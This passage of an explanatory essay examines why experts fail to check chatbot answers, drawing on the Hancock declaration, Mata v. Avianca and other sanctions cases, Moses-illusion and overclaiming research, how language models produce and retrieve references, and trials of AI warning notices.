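Correcting the sentence about the liver could make her less careful with the rest, because she may feel that she has checked the passage. This is a conjecture, though it fits the case of the researcher in London who verified one quotation and then accepted the ones around it.

### Jeff Hancock's declaration

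Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication at Stanford University, studies technology and misinformation. In 2024 he was an expert witness helping Minnesota's attorney general defend a state law against using deepfakes (realistic AI-generated media) to influence elections. His declaration, signed under penalty of perjury, cited two academic articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*.

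Hancock explained the errors in a second declaration. He had used GPT-4o and Google Scholar to compile a list of sources, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT ‘hallucinations’ in court statement* (2024). He then wrote his points as bullets, typed "[cite]" wherever he meant to add a reference later, and asked GPT-4o to turn the bullets into paragraphs. The model replaced the placeholders with invented references. "GPT-4o must have interpreted my note to myself as a command," he wrote, quoted in Route Fifty's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI* (2024). He pasted the paragraphs into his declaration. He did not notice the references when he reviewed the text, according to the law firm Dechert (2024).

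The expert who wrote the declaration knew that chatbots fabricate. The opposing lawyers found a February 2023 interview in which he had said that language models can "make stuff up". In the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion* (2024), they also pointed to his statement that he had "edited my declaration extensively". They argued that a careful review would have turned up articles that an expert in the field had never heard of. That criticism is reasonable, but it assumes that an unfamiliar title would alarm him, and researchers in a busy field come across unfamiliar papers all the time.

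Hancock told the court that he stood firmly behind his substantive points, which he could judge from his own knowledge. The opposing lawyers disputed some of these points, including his claim that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than text-based misinformation. The corrected declaration supported this claim with an editorial Hancock had written. The lawyers quoted the editorial as saying that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video, though it also included speculation that deepfakes could have a greater impact than verbal deception. The judge did not decide who was right. Still, the dispute shows a second benefit of looking up a reference, which is that the expert has to find out whether any real source supports her claim.

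The judge, Laura Provinzino, excluded Hancock's testimony on 10 January 2025. She accepted that he had not cited fake sources on purpose and called his explanation plausible, but wrote that the citations had shattered his credibility with the court. (Minnesota has kept its law so far. According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), an appeals court declined to block it because a plaintiff had waited 16 months to ask.)

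Provinzino was particularly troubled that Hancock normally validates citations with reference software when he writes academic articles, but did not do so for the court. This suggests that he usually checked citations because it was part of his routine for writing papers, more than because he doubted particular references. His knowledge of the literature did not make up for the missing check.

### Overlooking errors that contradict what one knows

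Experts who rely on their own knowledge to spot a chatbot's mistakes might miss some that they know enough to catch. When psychologists ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the Ark, people usually answer "two", even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson reported this "Moses illusion" in 1981, and *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes it as very robust. It is an example of knowledge neglect, in which people fail to use knowledge that they have.

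*The Moses illusion* sets out the explanation its authors consider best supported, which is that a reader first roughly compares the question with what she remembers and inspects the wording carefully only if the two don't match. Readers overlook the substitution of Moses for Noah because both are Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. If the question names Nixon instead, the illusion disappears.

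Chatbot errors may be especially likely to pass a rough comparison with what the expert knows. A language model generates likely continuations, so when it gets a word wrong, the wrong word is often closely related to the right one. For example, "The liver clears most cefazolin" is wrong because the kidneys do, but the liver clears many other drugs, so a reader would accept the error more easily than if the sentence said "the spleen".

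Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested whether expertise prevents such oversights. They asked graduate students in biology and history to watch for errors while answering questions from both fields. One question was "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" The forty-niners went to California for gold. The students overlooked fewer errors in their own field than in the other, and they were less likely to repeat those errors later.

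Graduate students missed some errors in their own field even when researchers had bolded and underlined the wrong words. The students had almost certainly read those words, so skimming can't be the whole explanation. For example, a memory researcher writes in an article republished by Brewminate that biology graduate students sometimes tried to answer a question based on the false premise that water contains helium, though they did so less often than history students.

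These were graduate students, and someone with twenty years in practice might do better. The questions also drew attention from the error by asking for something else, such as the name of a state. But experts often read chatbot answers in a similar way. The kidney specialist was looking for a dose to give her colleague and could easily have read past a statement about the liver.

Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that people also catch fewer of these errors when errors are rare. This resembles the low-prevalence effect in image searches, except that here people miss mistakes they know enough to catch.

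### Recognising things that do not exist

An expert can also make the opposite mistake of recognising something that does not exist. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) studied this in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* by asking people how well they knew various terms, some of them invented. In one study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then how well they knew 15 financial terms. Three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit", were invented. People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

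People might claim to know a term simply to look good, so in a further study the researchers warned some participants that the list contained fictitious items. The warning did not weaken the link between feeling knowledgeable and claiming to know things that do not exist. In another study, the researchers made people more confident in their knowledge of geography, and these people then claimed to be familiar with nonexistent places. Feeling expert therefore seems to cause some of the false recognition. One proposed mechanism, described by the British Psychological Society, is that an invented term such as "meta-toxin" feels familiar because it resembles real terms in the reader's memory.

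The experiments measured how expert people felt, not how much they knew, so they don't establish the Society's conclusion that experts are particularly vulnerable to overclaiming. The same three researchers later combined 17 studies and found that true expertise gives modest protection against it, according to a notice in the journal OBHDP (2024). A specialist who knows her field well but doesn't think of herself as an authority would be least likely to overclaim.

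None of these people were reading references, but a fabricated reference, like "annualized credit", combines familiar parts into something that doesn't exist. If the kidney specialist felt that she had come across the fourth paper before, that feeling would be poor evidence that the paper was real.

Experts may not feel unsure when they are wrong. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, asked experts and non-experts questions about climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and recorded how confident each person was in each answer. The experts were less overconfident overall, but when they chose a wrong answer, they were at least as confident in it as the non-experts were in theirs.

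An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose an expert gets 80% of the questions right and is on average 90% confident in her right answers and 70% confident in her wrong ones. Her average confidence is 86%, six points above her accuracy. A non-expert gets 50% right, with 75% confidence in his right answers and 65% in his wrong ones. His average confidence is 70%, 20 points above his accuracy. The expert is much less overconfident overall, but she is more confident in her wrong answers than he is in his. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game* explains the real results the same way: the experts looked better calibrated because they got more answers right. An expert who opens a source only when she feels unsure will therefore leave some of her mistakes unchecked.

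### Self-confidence and critical thinking at work

A survey of people who use AI in their jobs found that those with more confidence in their own ability scrutinised AI output more. We would expect the reverse if experts skipped checks mainly because they think too highly of themselves, as the findings above suggest.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three real tasks, and the researchers kept 936 after removing vague and duplicate ones. For each task, participants rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5 and said whether they had done any critical thinking. They reported doing so for 555 tasks, or 59%.

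Lee and colleagues then estimated how each kind of confidence was related to the odds of reporting critical thinking, holding the others constant. In their model, one extra point of confidence multiplies the odds by *e* raised to the power *b*, where *b* is the coefficient for that kind of confidence. The last column below applies this to a worker who starts with a 59% chance of reporting critical thinking.

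| One more point of confidence in | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Chance changes from 59% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | −0.69 | 0.50 | 42% |
| One's own ability to do the task | 0.26 | 1.30 | 65% |
| One's ability to evaluate the output | 0.31 | 1.36 | 66% |

People who tended to reflect on their work also reported more critical thinking. General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for people's confidence in the AI for the task at hand.

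Workers who felt capable reported more scrutiny, while those who thought the AI was capable reported less. One likely reason is that people who know a job can see what is wrong with an answer. A participant who directs concerts found the AI's suggested repertoire "very American-centric" and changed it. Someone new to the work might not have noticed the problem. In written answers, 58 participants described difficulty inspecting the AI's responses, some because they didn't know the subject.

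But critical thinking in this survey covered much more than checking. It included setting a goal, rewriting a prompt and changing the tone of an email. Of the 319 participants, 114 described comparing output with outside sources, and only 23 described checking the references it cited. A nurse, for example, compared a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetes patients with her hospital's guidelines. Even the figure of 114 may be generous, because the paper discusses people who relied on their own knowledge under the same heading. (These are counts of people who brought the subject up, so they don't show how often anyone checked.)

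The survey therefore weakens the idea that experts skip checks out of self-regard, but they may still be using their own knowledge in place of a check. A confident specialist may think hard about an answer, correct two of its claims, and truthfully report critical thinking without ever opening a source. Hancock could also have described his extensive editing as critical thinking.

The results also depend on what people noticed and remembered about their own thinking. Lee and colleagues first showed participants examples of critical thinking, such as verifying the accuracy of code, to help them recognise it. This may have made the answers more accurate, but it may also have encouraged people to say they had thought critically when they hadn't. Some participants confused putting less effort into a task with putting less effort into critical thinking. Participants also rated their own confidence,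 which may not match their skill.

The survey also cannot establish causes. Self-confidence may lead people to scrutinise an answer, but finding faults in an answer may also make people more confident. The participants worked in many occupations and about 72% were under 35, so the figures describe regular AI users more than experienced specialists.

### Checking more when one can't judge the answer

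*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports an online survey of 192 people, most of them in Germany or Switzerland, conducted in the winter of 2024–25. Among those who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did.

One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reported checking answers more when a mistake would have a greater impact, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they were less able to judge it "using my own knowledge". This rule would save a layperson from many mistakes, but an expert who followed it would check least in her own field, where she still couldn't recognise a false page number or an altered percentage.

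This is one person's remark, so it can't show how common the rule is. Others said more directly that they relied on plausibility. One verified answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear to me", and another followed a gut instinct when answers seemed strange. The researchers consider intuition useful, especially when people can't verify an answer, but warn that it can also create unwarranted confidence. The 38% figure also looks too high, because some people who said they always verified output admitted elsewhere that they accepted AI summaries uncritically.

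The rule is compatible with Lee and colleagues' results if people who know a subject think more about an answer but look up less of it. Neither survey tested this, since doing so would require a record of which sources people opened in and outside their own field.

### Does using AI weaken the skill?

Judging an answer by reading it works only while the expert keeps up her knowledge and skill. Lee and colleagues connect this to a paradox Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When automation takes over routine work, people still have to handle the exceptions, but they lose the practice that would prepare them to do so. Someone who thinks critically only about high-stakes answers may be out of practice when one arrives.

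This argument is about what could happen, and a one-time survey can't test it. People may also learn from using AI. Thirteen of the 319 participants said they scrutinised output partly to improve their own skills. One studied the AI's corrections to an important email and said his later emails needed fewer corrections.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspected growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations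 and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The fall is worrying, but the study doesn't prove that AI caused it. Venet Osmani, of Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. Patients were not randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have started to wait for the highlighting, a habit they could perhaps break more quickly.

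The knowledge a lawyer or researcher uses to judge a chatbot's answer may fade more slowly than a doctor's ability to spot a growth on a screen, which is a visual skill that doctors practise constantly. But that knowledge could also become less accurate as the expert absorbs errors. Bottoms and colleagues found that people who overlooked an error in one question were more likely to use it when answering later ones. A memory researcher's article on Brewminate describes a similar result for stories containing false information. Participants picked up false information equally often whether or not it contradicted what they had shown they knew on a trivia test two weeks earlier.

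The graduate students in Cantor and Marsh's experiment were less prone to this in their own field, so expertise probably gives some protection. But if the kidney specialist read past the sentence about the liver, it might seem slightly more familiar the next time a chatbot produced it, and she would be relying on the same memory to judge whether it was true.

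## Mistaken beliefs about where the answer comes from

A language model writes a chatbot's answers and can get them wrong. Someone who thinks the chatbot copies them from a database has little reason to check them, because whoever compiled the database should have done so already. This belief is partly true, since some chatbots search the web or a collection of documents before answering, but even then the model writes the answer and can make mistakes.

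### Answering without search

Suppose the kidney specialist asks a chatbot with no search tool for a trial of cefazolin in dialysis patients. As Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the program first combines her question with the earlier conversation and the company's own instructions, which she normally doesn't see. The model uses this text to calculate a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program picks a token, not always the most likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

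The model writes references in the same way. After "Post-dialysis cefazolin dosing in", it might give "haemodialysis" a probability of 50% and "high-flux" 20%. After the year, it produces a number that looks like a journal volume. It stores what it learned in training in its weights, which are numbers that stay fixed while people use the chatbot. The weights are not a library of papers, and the program never opens a paper while writing the reference.

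The reference may still be correct. Models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, and if thousands of documents cite a famous trial the same way, the true details may be the most likely continuation at every step. References to obscure papers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a reference has eight details and the model has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance that all eight are right is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so about a third of such references would contain an error.

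### Answering with retrieval

Retrieval means fetching stored documents and giving them to the model before it writes. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which the system finds documents that match the user's question, adds them to the prompt and instructs the model to base its answer on them.

For the kidney specialist, this would take four steps. First, the system turns her question into a search query. Second, a search engine returns passages, and the program inserts them into the text the model will continue. Third, the model writes an answer token by token, as before, except that the passages now influence which tokens are likely. Fourth, the system attaches citations to the answer. Only the search step looks anything up. Each step can fail (the examples are invented).

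| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The search finds nothing relevant, or the system never searches | The model answers from its weights, and the answer looks much the same |
| Fetched passages | The system fetches the wrong passage | The passage is about a different kind of dialysis |
| Generated text | The model misdescribes the right passage | The trial reported 71%, and the answer gives 91% |
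| Attached citations | The source does not support the claim | The link opens a real review that never mentions dosing after a session |

Confirming that the cited paper exists would not reveal the last three errors. Reading it would expose the wrong percentage and the irrelevant review. The wrong passage is harder to catch because the answer may match its source, so she would have to notice that the source describes patients unlike hers.

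Sadeddine and colleagues list other ways citations go wrong. A chatbot may cite a page that merely cites the original source, attribute an invented answer to a real source, or make up the source.

### How often the tools are wrong

AI tools for legal research combine a language model with a collection of real cases, so they come closer than most chatbots to looking things up. Magesh and colleagues tested leading tools in *Hallucination-Free* (2025) and found that they hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). If errors were independent, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one bad answer at the lower rate and 98% at the higher. The library was still quoting these rates in June 2026, but they describe older versions of the products and are a poor guide to current ones.

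The term "hallucination rate" is also easy to misread, because a test can use it to mean how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact, rather than how often its answers are wrong.

If a model's guessing rate on a test is 60%, then of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it guessed wrong on 60% and declined to answer the other 40%. This doesn't mean that 60% of all its answers were wrong.

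If this model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, it guesses wrongly on 180 of the other 300 and declines 120, so about 20% of the answers it gives are wrong. If a better version gets 900 right with the same guessing rate, it gives only 60 wrong answers, about 6% of its answers. A reader deciding whether to check would want to know what percentage of the model's answers to questions like hers are wrong, and the guessing rate alone doesn't provide that.

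### What the public thinks happens

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults about AI. Punya Mishra analysed the public data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). One question asked what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt, and offered four answers:

| Answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
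| Guessing the next words from learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer written by a human in the background | 6% |

The 28% who chose word prediction may include many who didn't know, since random guessing would have produced 25%. Regular users did no better, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing word prediction. Weekly use evidently doesn't teach people how a chatbot works, perhaps because generated and retrieved answers look alike. Only about half of respondents knew that AI "hallucination" means making things up, and users were slightly less likely to know this than non-users (49% against 52%).

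The question was a little unfair to people whose chatbots can search. A participant in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) thought the chatbot "went to Google or maybe the database that Google has". For a system with retrieval, this is more incomplete than wrong. Lin also counts calling language models "just autocomplete" as a misconception, because it describes how a model is trained and leaves out the tools a finished product may use. Still, even a chatbot that searches doesn't look up "the exact answer" and copy it out.

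A more recent survey suggests that the confusion has lasted. Rutgers reported in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* that 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, these users got an average of 49% right, about what they would have got by tossing a coin. The average for all 5,154 adults surveyed in July 2026 was 48%.

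Mishra suspects that believing the answers come from a database leads people to trust AI too much. This is plausible, but the Searchlight survey can't confirm it because it didn't measure whether people check answers. Some people who hold this belief may check anyway, since databases contain mistakes, and some who chose word prediction may never check.

### What doctors and lawyers know

The Searchlight respondents were members of the public, and nobody seems to have asked lawyers, doctors or researchers the same question. The closest survey of professionals covered whether they knew that AI makes things up. *Current Landscape of Generative AI Use as a Search Engine* (Miwa, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 2,850 first- and second-year resident physicians in Japan, collected in January 2025. Of those who answered the question, 64.6% agreed that they knew generative AI could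 "confabulate". The figure was 74.1% among those who used it as a search engine in clinical work and 58.4% among the rest.

About a quarter of the users did not say they knew that GenAI can confabulate, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. The researchers counted neutral answers as not knowing, so some of these users may have been unsure what "confabulate" meant. But the survey may also overstate awareness, because the statement "I know that GenAI has the potential to confabulate" reveals the fact being tested. The respondents were also residents, at the start of their careers, and about two-thirds of those invited did not complete the survey.

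*Physicians' Knowledge, Perceptions and Use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, a smaller survey, asked physicians at a hospital in Oman about their concerns. Of the respondents, 43.8% named reliability and 41.8% named lack of accuracy. Those who didn't name accuracy may still have known that the answers can be wrong.

Lawyers have had more instruction. A majority of the attorneys who responded to Law360's *The 2026 AI Survey* (2026) had received AI training. LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, a survey of 543 UK legal professionals in mid-2026, found that worries about inaccurate output were rising and that lawyers increasingly preferred AI grounded in trustworthy legal sources. LexisNexis sells such a product, so it has an interest in that finding. The preference makes sense, because retrieval from real cases should prevent some errors, and it becomes a problem only if lawyers conclude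 that a grounded answer needs no check.

### Steven Schwartz's "super search engine"

Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer with about 30 years of litigation experience, is the best-documented example of an expert who believed that a chatbot looks up its answers. His client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the suit because Mata had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz needed cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had extended the deadline.

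His firm's Fastcase research account gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used but knew about from the press and his family. According to Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), he told the court he had "falsely assumed" that it was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that the bankruptcy extended the deadline, then typed requests such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT responded with invented cases. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, and the firm filed it on 1 March 2023.

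On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz testified that he had thought, "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere." He reasoned that the case might be unpublished or difficult to access.

Schwartz did some checking, even though he believed ChatGPT was a search engine. He confirmed two of the chatbot's cases on Fastcase. He also searched for one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and could not find it, although his testimony leaves unclear whether he searched before or after the first filing. Because of his belief about ChatGPT, he had an innocent explanation for not finding the case.

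Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a chatbot invented a case, and his database lacks 30% of real cases. Failing to find the case should raise his estimate to about 3%. If the database lacks only 1% of real cases, the same failure should raise it to about 50%. But if he is certain that a chatbot can't invent cases, no number of failed searches will change his mind.

This is a charitable reading of Schwartz. The citation for *Varghese* placed it in the Federal Reporter, a series of published decisions, so it should have been easy to find. Schwartz knew of free websites that display such decisions. He testified that he had thought "F.3d", the standard abbreviation for the series, meant "federal district, third department", but Castel did not believe him.

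The belief also doesn't explain why he cited decisions he hadn't read. ChatGPT had given him only summaries and excerpts, and he quoted from those. Even if ChatGPT had been a search engine that found real cases, he would have needed to read them to learn whether they supported his argument.

In April, the court ordered the firm to produce the decisions, and the firm submitted the chatbot's excerpts. Schwartz later said the cases had convincing features, such as the names of judges from the right courts. But an attentive reading of *Varghese* would have exposed the fabrication. The text begins with a claim over a man's death and then turns to a different man who missed a flight because of overbooking, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

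Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that the case existed and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The model generates such a reply the same way it generated the case, so the reply adds no evidence unless the system searches for the case. After a long conversation that treats *Varghese* as real, the model is likely to answer "yes".

Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of this exchange. His first affidavit suggested that he had asked before filing and that ChatGPT's assurance had misled him. His later declaration said he had asked in May, when he already suspected the case was fake, and that the false assurance confirmed his suspicion. Castel counted the contradiction against him.

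Castel did not dispute that Schwartz had first taken ChatGPT for a search engine. But he rejected the claim that just before the court's order of 4 May, Schwartz still could not imagine ChatGPT fabricating cases. By then, Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, realised that the court couldn't find the cases either, and failed to find two of them himself. Castel found that Schwartz had consciously avoided confirming the truth, and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. The false belief may well explain the filing in March, but by late April it was at least partly an excuse.

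Schwartz was also working outside his specialty, since he had practised only in state courts and knew little about bankruptcy. His case is better evidence of what an experienced professional may believe about a new tool than of how specialists read answers in their own field.

(The case also shows that databases can contain fabrications. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* decision to his opinion as a warning, and according to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both initially imported its text, with links to the fake cases it cited. They removed it within days.)

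### The lawyer who blamed Westlaw

In July 2025, a lawyer in Louisiana appeared to make a newer version of the same mistake in federal court. She had asked to move a lawsuit to another court, and the defendants had flagged three of her citations as suspicious. She replied that she had "mistakenly verified" them with Westlaw Precision, an AI-assisted research tool, instead of Westlaw's ordinary database. 404 Media included this among the lawyers' explanations it published. Her account, if true, would be an example of a professional checking one AI's output with another.

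In *Nora v. M & A Transport* (2025), a lawyer told the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana that her citations came from Westlaw. The judge asked for her research history, and the citations weren't in it. The lawyer then said that a colleague had emailed them to her. Under oath, she agreed that Westlaw had not generated them. She had "assumed" it was the source because she did all her own research there, and she had not checked her search history before telling the court so. The judge fined her $1,000 for failing to verify the cases and for misstating where they came from.

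The case is therefore poor evidence that Westlaw's AI misleads lawyers. But if her testimony was honest, her mistake about the source of her citations was more basic than Schwartz's, because she misidentified the tool itself. People who work from shared drafts and forwarded emails can easily lose track of which sentences came from a chatbot, and they can't be wary of AI text they don't recognise as such.

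One of her three citations was to a case that did not exist. Another paired the name of a real decision with the citation of a different one, and neither decision discussed her point. The third correctly cited a real case, but that case had nothing to do with moving a lawsuit to another court.

### Does ignorance still explain skipped checks?

Schwartz's belief was easier to excuse in early 2023, when few lawyers had heard of fabricated citations. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata v. Avianca* 289 times, by Lexis's count. The UNC law librarian who reported that figure attributes the continuing stream of cases to risks that are already known.

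Some lawyers still say they did not know that AI could invent sources. A California lawyer fined $10,000 in 2025 told the court he had been unaware that generative AI frequently fabricates sources, according to 404 Media. A New York lawyer said he "had no idea" his AI research tools could invent cases. They may have been telling the truth, since the survey of Japanese residents suggests that many professionals had not heard about the problem by early 2025. But like the lawyers who blamed deadlines, they were explaining themselves to judges, and Schwartz's shifting accounts are a reason to treat such explanations with caution.

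The Japanese figures allow a rough estimate of how many skipped checks ignorance could explain. Among the residents who used AI as a search engine, 25.9% did not say they knew that it confabulates. Even if none of them knew, they never checked an answer, and they used AI as often as the others, they would account for most of the skipped checks only if the remaining 74.1% skipped fewer than 35% of theirs. If the residents who knew skipped half of their checks, they would account for 59% of all skipped checks. Nobody measured how often these residents checked, but ignorance would have to change behaviour to an extreme degree to be the main cause, even in a group where it was common.

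Jeff Hancock's case is direct evidence that knowing about fabrication isn't enough to prevent mistakes. He knew about it but made the narrower mistake of not expecting new references when he asked GPT-4o to turn his notes into prose.

Mistaken trust in a particular tool probably explains more skipped checks today than the belief that chatbots never fabricate. An expert may know that ChatGPT invents cases but assume that a legal publisher's AI does not. 404 Media reports that one lawyer in Washington, DC, told a court he had used Westlaw for twenty years before starting to use Lexis's AI product as "a natural language search engine". He had never had a problem with it, so he ignored its warning and did not double-check the citations. In a Mississippi case, FindLaw reports, a lawyer wrote her filings with a program called First Drafts and didn't check the authorities. The company said it had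 warned users to verify the program's work independently.

Such beliefs are hard to keep accurate because tools differ and keep changing. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined logs of programming conversations and inferred eight kinds of misconception from what users typed. A person may use one chatbot at work that can read her employer's documents but not the internet, and a different program that can open files on her own computer. What she learns about the first may be false of the second, and an update can change either.

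Experts could avoid much of this difficulty by checking important claims, whatever tool produced them. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, says that lawyers can easily avoid false citations if they know how the tools work and are committed to verifying the material. The commitment matters more, because lawyers catch fabricated cases by reading every case before they cite it, whether they believe ChatGPT is a search engine or can explain token probabilities. Researchers have used warnings and training to test whether teaching people how models work makes them check more often.

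## Warnings and training

The simplest way to encourage experts to check chatbot answers is to warn them that chatbots make mistakes, but many already know this. Two cases from 2026, for example, involved people who write about AI.

Axios reports that Benj Edwards, a reporter who covered AI, lost his job for publishing AI-fabricated quotations in a story about a rogue AI agent. Scientific American reports that *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI is shaping public discourse, contained more than half a dozen fabricated or misattributed quotations produced by AI, which its author acknowledged in May. Neither account explains how the quotations got past the writers, but a notice that AI invents quotations could hardly have told either of them anything new. Both cases may have drawn attention partly because of the irony, so they don't suggest that people who write about AI are unusually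 careless.

People who doubt a chatbot's work in general don't always check it either. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of making charts used ChatGPT to make and interpret them. Eight participants voiced doubts about its output, and one said, "I don't really trust it when it comes to complicated graphs." They still rarely verified its work.

### ChatGPT's standard warning

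Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short case descriptions, which the researchers had written to fit two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis for each. Students then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, after which they could change their answer. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

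Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% of the time with it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). Given the 15.3% rate without the notice, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 8% to 32% with it. The trial therefore found no sign that the notice mattered, but it can't rule out a large effect in either direction.

The students also kept their own diagnosis about 85% of the time, so the notice had little reliance to reduce. Kıyak and colleagues similarly suggest that the students already saw ChatGPT as having so little credibility that the notice could hardly lower it. The trial can't show whether the notice would fail with people who trust a chatbot too much, such as a lawyer who mistakes it for a search engine.

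The evidence for the floor is a little weaker than it looks. The researchers calculated the "weight of advice", which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far people move toward an adviser's answer. The students averaged 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis. But the students had only two diagnoses to choose from, so each could move all the way or not at all, and the 0.15 seems to be the share of answers that changed. A student whose confidence in her diagnosis fell from 90% to 55% would count as unmoved. If she had been estimating a number, she could have moved part of the way.

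The study measured whether students took ChatGPT's advice, so it can't show whether they checked it, as the second half of the notice told them to. Changing a diagnosis also wasn't necessarily a mistake, since both diagnoses fitted the case. One result hints that the notice made students think harder. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others (*p* = 0.059). This difference could be due to chance, but extra thought that didn't change a student's answer wouldn't show up in the main result.

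### Does lower trust lead to more checking?

Warnings are usually meant to lower people's trust in AI so that they will check its output more carefully. But a warning may not lower trust, and people who trust AI's output less may still not check it more carefully.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in all, in which a misleading AI-generated article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Some participants first read a passage about AI's limitations. The second experiment's 301-word version explained, among other things, that AI tools can invent statistics, quotations and studies. These passages lowered general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A disclaimer tested in the first experiment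 had no effect either. Correcting the article's misinformation did reduce its influence, and combining the correction with the warning passage eliminated it.

So people can think less of AI in general without applying that opinion to the text they are reading. The correction worked better, but someone has to check the article before correcting it.

Other warnings have changed what people believe. In an online experiment with 208 Korean adults, reported in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (2025), a warning about AI hallucination made participants less likely to accept AI-generated misinformation (*p* = 0.001). However, people can doubt a claim without opening a source to check it.

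The link between trust and checking is also uncertain. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) compared how much people said they trusted chatbots with how much they said they checked the answers, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Even if the correlation were −0.15, trust would account for only about 2% of the variation in checking.

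This result seems to contradict the experiment with the warm chatbot, in which people who trusted it more checked less. But that experiment measured trust only after the task, and *Verification Without Distrust* relied on single ratings, which are so crude that they could miss a real relationship. Neither study lowered people's trust to see whether they then checked more, so neither shows whether a warning that damages a chatbot's reputation would lead people to check its answers.

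### Warning about specific weaknesses

A reader given only a general warning doesn't know where to look for errors. Suppose a chatbot's report contains ten references, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, and 90 other claims, each with a 1% chance. On average, 2.9 of the 100 claims will be wrong. A reader who knows only that about 3% of the claims are wrong, and checks ten at random, will check an average of 0.29 wrong claims. A reader who knows that references are the most error-prone will check those ten and cover an average of two wrong claims, about seven times as many for the same number of checks.

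Researchers at Boston University tested whether students act on this kind of information. They warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, gave them related tasks to do with it, and measured whether they checked its answers. According to Scientific American, the warning about summaries made students significantly more likely to verify ChatGPT's summaries. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students verified the mathematics. The magazine gives no percentages, so the size of the first warning's effect is unclear.

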